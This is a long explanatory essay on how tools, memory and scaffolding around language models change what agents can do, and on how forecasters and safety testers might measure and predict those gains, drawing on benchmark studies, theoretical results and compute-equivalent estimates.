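# Forecasting the new capabilities that tools and scaffolding will create in AI models

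## What are tools and scaffolds, and what is there to forecast?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers usually make one in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training*, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, then shapes how the model behaves. Even after both stages, the model by itself only answers one input and stops, and it retains nothing from the exchange. For it to repair software or search the web, someone has to write a program around it, called a *scaffold*.

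Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Scaffolds can keep changing after that, and people outside the company that trained the model can write them. So a scaffold invented next year can change what a model trained this year can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, when only the scaffold changed. Forecasters face a harder problem when a scaffold brings a much larger change, or an ability that no existing test measures.

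### Parts and names

A *tool* is an outside program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a command line or a calculator. The model only writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and its inputs. The scaffold picks out the request, runs the program and puts the result into the model's next input.

*Memory* works in a similar way. It is information stored outside the weights and added back to the input later. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with an empty history. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it then loads the beginning of a file of notes from earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The model can seem to remember last week's work because it has read these notes.

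An *agent* is a model and its scaffold acting together over many steps towards a goal. The scaffold settles the design questions that the model leaves open. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists these as which observations reach the model, which actions it may take, where long-term information is stored, and how anyone checks the work or recovers from a failure.

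Many authors say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and those who use both words disagree about the difference. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and determines when to stop. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven coding systems, call the structural code a scaffold and the finished product that contains it a harness. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, uses "harness" for the whole and "scaffolding" for its parts, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words as synonyms.

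It is impractical to insist on any of these distinctions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the running program keeps rebuilding the instructions and tool lists that supposedly came before it, so the two layers do not stay separate. The broad sense of "scaffold" is also the useful one for forecasting, and it covers all the software around the model, whatever its maker calls it. It excludes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and so belongs to post-training, and the *evaluation harness*, which is the testing software that hands tasks to a complete agent and grades the results.

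### One small bug

In an example from Anthropic's guide for developers, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command, which reports three failures, and adds the error messages to the conversation.

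The scaffold calls the model again with the longer conversation. The model makes two requests, to read the faulty file and its test file, and the scaffold supplies their contents. On the third call, the model produces an edit and a command to run the tests again. All three tests pass. On the fourth call, the model reports the fix in a sentence and makes no tool request, so the scaffold treats the job as finished.

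*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold queries the model, runs the tool it calls, appends the result, and repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Each call starts from the text that the scaffold sends. By the third call, that text includes the error messages and both files, so the model can write a sensible edit.

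A run can stop when the model sends a message without a tool request, but developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have ended this run before the edit. The tests would still be failing, and the run would be scored on a benchmark as a failure to fix the bug, even though the same model fixes it in four turns.

### The same loop as three procedures

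Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, turn this loop into a definition. A scaffold *h* is three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*, which run a model *m* on a task *x*. At step *t* the run has a state $s_t$, made up of the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the budget that remains. As long as $T(s_t) = 0$, the scaffold repeats

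$$c_t = C(s_t), \quad a_t \text{ drawn from } \pi_m(c_t), \quad (s_{t+1}, o_t) \text{ drawn from } U(x, s_t, a_t).$$

*C* builds the model's input $c_t$ from the state. The model then samples an action $a_t$ from $\pi_m$, its probability distribution over possible responses to that input. *U* carries out the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state. *T* determines when the episode ends. In the auth.ts job, *C* combined the conversation and the tool list, *U* ran the tests and saved their output, and *T* checked for a reply without a tool request. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), and a grader scores its whole run between 0 and 1.

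The model appears in only one of the three expressions, and it responds to $c_t$, not $s_t$. If *C* leaves out the one file that matters, a better model may guess well or ask for the file, but it cannot read it. On long jobs, *C* has to leave something out because a model accepts only a limited amount of text per call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the job.

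The definition covers scaffolds of any size. Barbaste and colleagues found one research system, mini-SWE-agent, that consists of a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps, all in about 100 lines of Python. The largest systems in their collection are commercial products with a million lines of code.

### Why "what can this model do?" is an incomplete question

A benchmark score comes from a pair (*m*, *h*), but people usually treat it as a fact about *m*. Zhang and colleagues observe that people also use the score to measure the field's progress and to choose which agent to deploy. They argue that only the last use is well defined, because it is the only one in which the score describes what produced it, the agent. To draw any conclusion about the model from a score, one has to fix at least the tools, the budget and the stopping rule.

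*JFinBench* (2026) tested twelve models on questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams, once without tools and once with a command line and web access. Every model scored higher with tools, and GLM 5.3 Flash gained 29.9 percentage points. In one run, an agent looked up the statutes in force on the exam's reference date and correctly answered a question it had got wrong from memory. A model without tools can at least attempt exam questions, but it cannot attempt some other tasks, such as changing a file on a server.

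An agent's budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, matters as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that agents can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raises the estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

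The stopping rule can affect how well an agent performs, though it is easy to overlook. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) recorded which limit ended each failed run in a set of synthetic tool tasks, and found that most ended at a limit the scaffold imposed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested agents under a limit of 5 million tokens, which many runs reached. When the experimenters stopped enforcing the limit, some agents did substantially better, though most still fell short for other reasons. Agents can also stop too early. One agent delivered 49 answers to a workload of millions and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

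The wording of a single instruction can affect an agent's performance. Rodionov changed one sentence in an agent's prompt to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small program then told it to continue. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player must discover, rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four configurations. The agents also used more tokens, which may explain some of the gain.

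The model is still a major factor. In *MedicalHarness* it explained 58% of the variation in scores, while the scaffold and its fit with the model together explained about a quarter. *JFinBench* ranked its twelve models in nearly the same order with tools as without. Asking what a model can do is therefore reasonable, but the question is incomplete without the tools and scaffold it will use.

A model's capability could be defined as what it can do under the best scaffold that people might build without already knowing the answers. The restriction is necessary because a scaffold with the answers typed into it would score 100% with any model. Safety testers have good reason to want this figure, since users will inevitably try to make a model more powerful once they have it, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk. But most of these scaffolds do not exist yet, so testers today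 can measure only a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its own results as a lower bound, even though it used larger budgets, automatic summaries and up to 999 submissions per attempt. It kept these techniques deliberately simple and did not tailor a scaffold to each benchmark. How far the true figure lies above such a bound depends partly on what programmers will think of, which no measurement of the model's weights can reveal.

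### Scores, kinds and dates

"Forecasting what scaffolds will do" covers three different tasks, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the others.

A *score forecast* predicts how well a known kind of agent will do on a known test. For example, AISI tries to estimate an agent's results at a very large token budget from runs at small budgets. The agent and the test both already exist, so anyone willing to pay for the large run can check the forecast.

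A *kind forecast* names an ability that no system has yet shown. For example, FunSearch, a scaffold that used a language model to search for solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics, found some that were significantly better than the best human solutions. AISafety.info counts this among the first scientific discoveries to depend critically on a language model. A forecaster would have had to predict that a model inside some program would produce new mathematics. Extrapolating benchmark scores does not produce such a forecast, because it only predicts performance on tests that already exist.

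A *date forecast* estimates when models will reach a given capability. For example, AISI asks how long it will be until agents can manage 16-hour tasks if they can complete 8-hour ones today. It earlier estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks agents could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it with 50 million tokens, which cuts the doubling time by more than a third. The forecast date therefore depends on the token budget used in the test, even without a new scaffold.

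Forecasters can easily get one of these right and another wrong. AISafety.info says that some early enthusiasts expected progress in scaffolding to be almost trivial, and thought it might quickly lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. That did not happen on their schedule, but AISI's figures show that agents can now handle many hours' worth of skilled human work. The enthusiasts may have been partly right about the kind of system to expect and badly wrong about the date.

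## How can a scaffold give a system abilities that its model lacks?

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability it adds must come from the text it feeds the model, the programs it runs on the model's output, and the number of times it repeats this cycle. Existing systems use these to fetch facts and exact results, keep persistent state, choose among many answers, divide work, and check work. Forecasters need to distinguish these five uses because each depends on something different outside the model.

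### Facts and exact results

A model whose training ended months ago cannot know today's date, and early language models were also poor at arithmetic. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Suppose the model is writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. It can interrupt its sentence to write the calculator's name, the input 400 / 1400 and an arrow. At the arrow, the software pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts the result, 0.29. The model then continues its sentence with "29%".

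GPT-J did not know this format. Schick and colleagues therefore had the model insert possible calls into ordinary web text, ran them, and kept the ones that made the next words easier to predict. A call stayed in the data if

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau.$$

Here $L^+$ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it is given the call and its result. $L^-$ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Fine-tuning on the examples that passed this filter taught the model when to call each tool.

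Toolformer combines a scaffold with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, but the experiment measures their effects separately. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, plain GPT-J scored 7.5%. The fine-tuned model scored 14.8% with tool calls switched off and 40.4% with them on, so most of the gain came from the live calculator. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger than GPT-J, scored 14.0% without tools. On questions such as which weekday it was 30 days ago, the calendar raised the fine-tuned model's score from 5.9% with tools off to 27.3% with them on.

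The model still has to make useful tool calls. In a text about 85 patients (23%), Toolformer used the calculator to divide 85 by 23, and the result, 3.70, was correct but useless. Models below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most of the tools. Toolformer also could not pass one tool's result to another, so it could not look up the date and then search for the club a footballer played for on that date.

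The earlier *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser and let it take a sequence of actions. On each call, the model receives the question, part of the current page and a short summary of the browser's state. It must reply with one command from a fixed list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, go back or finish. The scaffold carries out the command and writes a new summary. When browsing ends, the scaffold gives the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model uses them to write an answer.

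GPT-3 could not have used this browser straight after pretraining because it had not been trained on the commands. It could already read a page and write a paragraph about it, and about 6,000 human demonstrations taught it the command format. Human judges preferred the resulting answers, which were also improved by the selection described below, to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time.

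### Programs that outlast the job

In WebGPT, each call starts afresh and the summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft through a text interface, has a more useful memory made up of small scripts. It learns by writing these scripts and can use them later, according to *Scaffolded LLMs*, an online essay on the risks of such systems.

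Suppose that making a certain tool takes 40 correct actions, and that the agent eventually writes a script that performs them. A project that needs five of these tools then takes five calls to code that has already worked, instead of 200 correct actions. Scripts can call other scripts, so projects can keep growing while the model makes about the same number of choices.

An agent that saves its scripts in a library can do more after a week than on its first day, even though nobody has retrained the model. Tests of a fresh copy will therefore tend to underestimate it. Other models can also use the library. *Scaffolded LLMs* cites a system by Cai and colleagues in which the expensive GPT-4 writes tools and a smaller model uses them. However, a faulty script causes the same error in every job that calls it.

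### Many answers, one choice

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues describe a system that produces 100 answers to a maths problem, uses a trained verifier to rate them, and submits the highest-rated one. This takes about 200 times as much computation as answering once.

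If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one right answer. The scaffold then has to find it. The tests that come with a programming problem may do this almost perfectly, but a verifier that is itself a language model may not. Suppose it approves every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right with probability

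$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29.$$

That is far better than 2%, but only a better verifier would improve it further; generating a thousand answers instead of a hundred would not. Another method needs no verifier and submits the most common answer, which works as long as the model does not give any one wrong answer more often than the right one.

WebGPT also used selection. Its best version produced 64 answers and submitted the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. Judges preferred this answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the model to get higher ratings from the second model, judges preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that selection did better partly because the web is unpredictable, and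 with 64 attempts the system can visit many more sites and then evaluate what it found.

### Work divided among copies

Scaffolds can also split a job among separate calls to the same model. Davidson and colleagues describe agents that assign sub-tasks to copies of themselves, and a programming system called Parsel. In Parsel, the model breaks a program into functions and describes each one in ordinary language. The model writes several versions of every function, and the scaffold searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel's pass rate was 75% higher than that of the code-writing models AlphaCode and Codex when sampled directly.

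Suppose a program needs three functions and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will write the whole program correctly 0.8% of the time, and ten complete attempts give about an 8% chance of a correct one. If the model instead writes ten versions of each function separately, which is the same amount of code, the chance of at least one correct version is 89% for each function and 71% for all three. The scaffold has to test up to 1,000 combinations, but running these tests doesn't require the model and takes little computation.

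The improvement from 8% to 71% is possible without the model becoming a better programmer, as long as the job splits cleanly into parts and there is a test that can identify the right combination. Many jobs meet neither condition, and whether a team of agents then does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task.

### Checking, and the arithmetic of long tasks

The coding agent that fixed auth.ts ran the tests, read the error messages and edited the file. With selection, it would have discarded the faulty version and started again. By checking and retrying, an agent can keep the parts that work and repair the rest, and on a long job it can fix an early mistake before it spoils the later steps.

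If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task that requires every step to be right succeeds $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects every error caught, reliability per step rises to 99.9%, and success on the whole task rises to $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$. The result hardly changes if 1% of the corrections fail.

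| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The two agents look almost the same step by step, but on a benchmark of 500-step tasks, the first almost never succeeds and the second usually does. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second. People could reasonably call this a new ability, even though the first agent could take every step that the second takes.

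A forecaster who had measured the reliability of single steps, and knew that a checker would be added, could have predicted the jump in score. The 0.7% score alone would have given them little to extrapolate from. The formula is a simplification, because real tasks contain steps that do not matter, and agents sometimes notice an early mistake much later and go back.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

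The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often will not be. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one task out of a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average reliability per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% that the formula predicts. Forecasters therefore cannot predict the score from average reliability alone.

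Correlated errors do more damage when the worker and the checker share them. If three in ten of the worker's errors come from a shared misconception, the checker misses all of those and catches nine in ten of the rest. The error rate per step then falls only to 0.37%, and success over 100 steps is about 69% instead of 90%. Even if the checker caught all the other errors, the success rate would only reach about 74%. Asking the same model to look again does little about a shared misconception, but running the code might expose it.

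False alarms can also introduce errors. If the checker objects to 5% of correct steps, and the agent gets one in ten of these wrong when it tries to fix them, about 0.5% of steps will have new errors. Success over 100 steps then drops from 90% to about 55%. An agent that was already very reliable could therefore do worse with such a checker than without one.

Engineers of quantum computers face a similar problem. Their threshold theorems show, roughly, that a machine made of unreliable parts can become very reliable without growing much, provided each part's error rate is below a certain level. *Scaffolded LLMs* considers whether something similar might hold for scaffolds and gives two reasons for doubt. The theorems usually assume random errors, while copies of a language model tend to make the same ones, and the part that corrects errors is often a language model too. The essay leaves open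 how serious this is in practice, which has to be settled by measuring real workers and checkers together.

### What written steps and memory add in theory

Computer scientists have studied what repeated calls and memory add in principle. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process but adds no layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that according to essentially all known results, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is.

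Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps is probably outside that class. The task becomes easy if the model can write before answering, because it can write down the order after each swap, and the next pass then needs only the latest order and the next swap. Any scaffold that feeds a model's output back into its input lets the model work this way.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much such written steps add. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input. Several of the limits rest on widely believed conjectures.

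| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes tracking the cups |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory; probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
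| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Behind the table is a chain of inclusions. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

The left side means that a transformer can imitate $t(n)$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t(n)$ tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer finds out what is on a square of the machine's tape by looking back for the most recent write to that square. The right side means that a machine with about as much memory as there are written steps can do everything the transformer can.

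These results describe what the best possible weights could do in a slightly modified design with idealised attention. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they have not shown training would find such weights.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so by itself it is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans added a memory with no size limit. The scaffold fetches an instruction from this memory and gives it to the model. It then picks out assignments such as "set this variable to 1" from the model's reply, stores them and fetches the next instruction.

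With 15 instructions, this system imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The machine has to handle only 29 distinct situations, and Schuurmans confirmed that the model responds correctly in every one. So given enough time and memory, the system could compute anything that any computer can.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the separate memory. Its scaffold adds each output to the end of a long string and moves the model's reading window along it, so the string serves as the memory. The paper showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applies all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same universal machine.

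### Why universality predicts so little

In a sense, any decent language model can do anything inside the right scaffold, but this means little in practice. In the same paper, Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which is a table that chooses the next symbol based on the previous three, can also imitate any Turing machine. No one expects such a table to repair software, so the ability to imitate any Turing machine cannot explain why Gemini is useful.

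The theorem doesn't account for how much computation the system needs. In the 2024 construction, moving the imitated machine one square to the right on a tape of $n$ symbols takes $n(n-1)^2+3n$ rounds, each with a call to the model. For a tape of 100 symbols, that is about 980,000 calls. *Scaffolded LLMs* gives a simpler example. A language model can act as a NOR gate, a component that is enough to build any digital circuit, so a scaffold could make a computer out of language models, though an extremely inefficient one.

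Reliability is another obstacle. Schuurmans calls the 2023 system's behaviour "brittle". Some models failed altogether, and he could not get dependable answers to "if this, do that, otherwise do something else" instructions. He had to find a wording that worked for all 29 cases. Ordinary tasks have no short list of cases to check in advance, and a model that errs once in a thousand calls would not complete 980,000 of them without an error.

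Above all, a universal machine can perform a task only if someone has already written the program for it. It will play excellent chess if someone loads an excellent chess program, but the credit belongs mostly to the programmer. A forecaster cannot use the universality theorems to determine whether a model can devise the program itself, or whether anybody will write it.

### Revealed or created?

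It can be unclear whether such an ability belongs to the model or to the scaffold. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that can add, and can multiply if the prompt explains in full detail how to do it by repeated addition. The prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had, or the model may have learned a new one while reading. They regard distinguishing these two cases as an open problem and warn that confusing them leads people to overestimate the model.

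Tools raise the same difficulty. Anwar and colleagues suggest borrowing from game theory, for instance the Shapley value, which credits each member of a team with its average contribution over every order in which the members could join. In Toolformer's maths results, for example, the fine-tuned model scores 14.8 alone and 40.4 with its tools. If the tools count as a single member that would score zero alone, the model's credit is the average of 14.8 and 40.4, or 27.6 points, and the tools get the remaining 12.8. This divides a known score fairly, but it cannot predict the score with a different tool.

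Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a more practical test, based on what a model can produce within a finite budget. They set a budget because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, which makes it pointless to ask whether it could ever produce the right answer. They call the set of behaviours the model can produce within the budget its *accessible support*. A method elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

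Li and Liu distinguish four kinds of behaviour. The first appears in ordinary use. The second is rare but turns up if one samples enough answers. The third lies behind a barrier, because it needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling will not preserve. The fourth is out of reach without new information or further learning. Li and Liu are writing about post-training, but they name search, tools and outside feedback as ways across a barrier, and scaffolds supply these.

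Their analysis also shows why a sudden improvement is weak evidence of a new ability. Suppose training rewards answer $a$ more than answer $b$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If $p_0$ gives the original probabilities, $q$ the new ones and $R$ the rewards, then

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

If $b$ was originally a thousand times as likely as $a$, then $a$ overtakes it once $a$'s reward exceeds $b$'s by about $6.9\beta$. A user might see a behaviour appear suddenly, though the model could produce it all along.

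By this test, selecting among many answers mostly elicits an ability the model already has, because a right answer has to be among the candidates. A calendar creates an ability, at least for the system as a whole, because a model cannot reliably guess today's date. Checking can do either, depending on the length of the task. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 500-step task about seven times in a thousand, so heavy sampling would reveal the ability. It completes a 2,000-step task about twice in a billion attempts, too rarely for any tester to see, but 13.5% of the time with the checker described earlier. The checker works the same way in both tasks, so the line between eliciting and creating an ability depends largely on how many attempts a tester can make. Li and Liu accept this, and define accessible support relative to a model, a sampling method, a way of judging success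 and a budget.

The two views lead to different forecasting methods. If scaffolds mainly reveal abilities the model already has, testers can sample the model thousands of times, count the rare successes, and estimate how much a better prompt or verifier would raise the success rate. Gains from scaffolding should also shrink as developers get better at drawing out those abilities. If scaffolds mainly create abilities, a thousand failures are weak evidence of what the model will be unable to do later, because the missing part may be a database, a checker or a library of scripts that nobody has built yet. Forecasters would then have to predict what programmers will build as well as how the model will behave.

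Each view is right about some abilities, and a forecaster can often find out which applies. If heavy sampling produces even a few successes, the forecaster can forecast a score from the success rate and the quality of the available checkers. If it produces none, the forecaster can then measure how reliably the model performs the separate steps, and whether it can use the missing tool when someone supplies it. GPT-3 could already read and summarise before it had a browser, while the smallest models in the Toolformer experiments gained little from a calculator they had been trained to use.

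## How large are the gains, and do they shrink as models improve?

The gains from a calculator, a browser and an elaborate agent are hard to compare because five percentage points on one benchmark can be a bigger improvement than twenty on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common unit. More training compute raises scores on a wide range of tests in a fairly regular way, so researchers can express the gain from a tool or scaffold as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

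### Gains measured in training compute

The resulting measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement's effect. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score $p$ without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, this time with the enhancement.
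3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide one by the other. The gain is $C'/C$.

GPT-J, the model behind Toolformer, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 20 times as many. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering it beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, so the gain there is above 7. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translator, so the gain there is about 1. Each gain applies only to a particular test, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a system as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

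Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They use "scaffolding" narrowly, for programs that structure a model's reasoning or pass information between copies of it. In the broad sense, a scaffold can provide the first four kinds of enhancement, though some also need a little fine-tuning.

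| Enhancement | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| WebGPT's browser | Tools | Above 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Same |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
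| LATS agent | Scaffolding | Above 10 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier rating 100 answers | Solution choice | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT | Data | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Same |

Chain of thought means prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. LATS explores a tree of possible actions. It runs code, estimates how promising each branch is using the results and the model's ratings, and returns to the better ones. InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences.

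Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks, and no enhancement had a one-time cost above 10% of the original training cost. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so an enhancement costing 0.1% of that would take about $50,000. Many groups that could never train such a model can afford to enhance one. Enhancements can also make each answer more expensive. Someone who wants to demonstrate an ability once can easily pay 80 times the usual price for an answer, but a company with millions of customers may not be able to.

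### Why most of these figures are bounds

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain, because the small model might have beaten an even larger one. For LATS, they compared GPT-3.5 inside the agent with GPT-4 using simple prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, which is the basis for the "above 10" figure.

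Without a suitable pair, one can extrapolate. Assume that a score rises by the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. If multiplying compute by $r$ adds $d$ points, and the enhancement adds $g$ points, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = r^{\,g/d}.$$

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 and used about ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, so its estimated gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. This estimate is very sensitive to the inputs. If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, with its final answers chosen by a vote among several attempts, the same method gives a gain of 1.2 million times on one maths benchmark. Davidson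 and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, and think the problem is the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

Even the lower bounds can be too high. The definition assumes that developers trained each model as efficiently as its compute allowed, but the largest model in the chain-of-thought comparison, Google's PaLM 540B, was trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained model with the same compute would have scored higher, and the smaller model might not have beaten it. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains. Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks on which their own methods do well. A very large gain may only mean that extra training barely improves scores on that test, because the formula goes to infinity as $d$ approaches zero.

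The measure is undefined for many agents. The third step is to estimate how much compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. A plain model cannot play Minecraft or operate a laboratory robot however long it is trained, because it has no way to act, so $C'$ does not exist in the cases where a scaffold makes the biggest difference. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent scaffolds with each other instead, which they could not do in 2023 because few such results existed.

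### SaferAI's attempt at a trend

As part of SaferAI's risk assessments, Eli and Joel tried to find out how quickly these gains accumulate. They focused on models with published or stolen weights, since people can keep building scaffolds for these indefinitely.

Eli and Joel extended Davidson and colleagues' data and very roughly estimated the rate of improvement. They mainly concluded that the data could not support a good forecast and that experiments were needed. One problem was that each figure in the earlier survey came from a single paper with its own benchmark and family of models, so a larger gain in a later year might reflect an easier comparison. The survey also did not show how enhancements combine. Three enhancements that each gave a 5-fold gain would together give a 125-fold gain if their effects multiplied, but only a 5-fold gain if they all fixed the same weakness.

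Eli and Joel wanted the experiments to measure how well enhancements combine. They also wanted to test dangerous abilities directly, without relying on compute-equivalent gains or the idea of an average task. Testing them directly is important for risk assessment because a large average gain could come entirely from harmless tasks.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, directly measured success rates across successive improvements to GPT-4. Its 195 tasks included repairing servers, building small web services, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used these tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

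METR first kept the scaffold simple and varied the model. The base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then kept this model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose to 38%.

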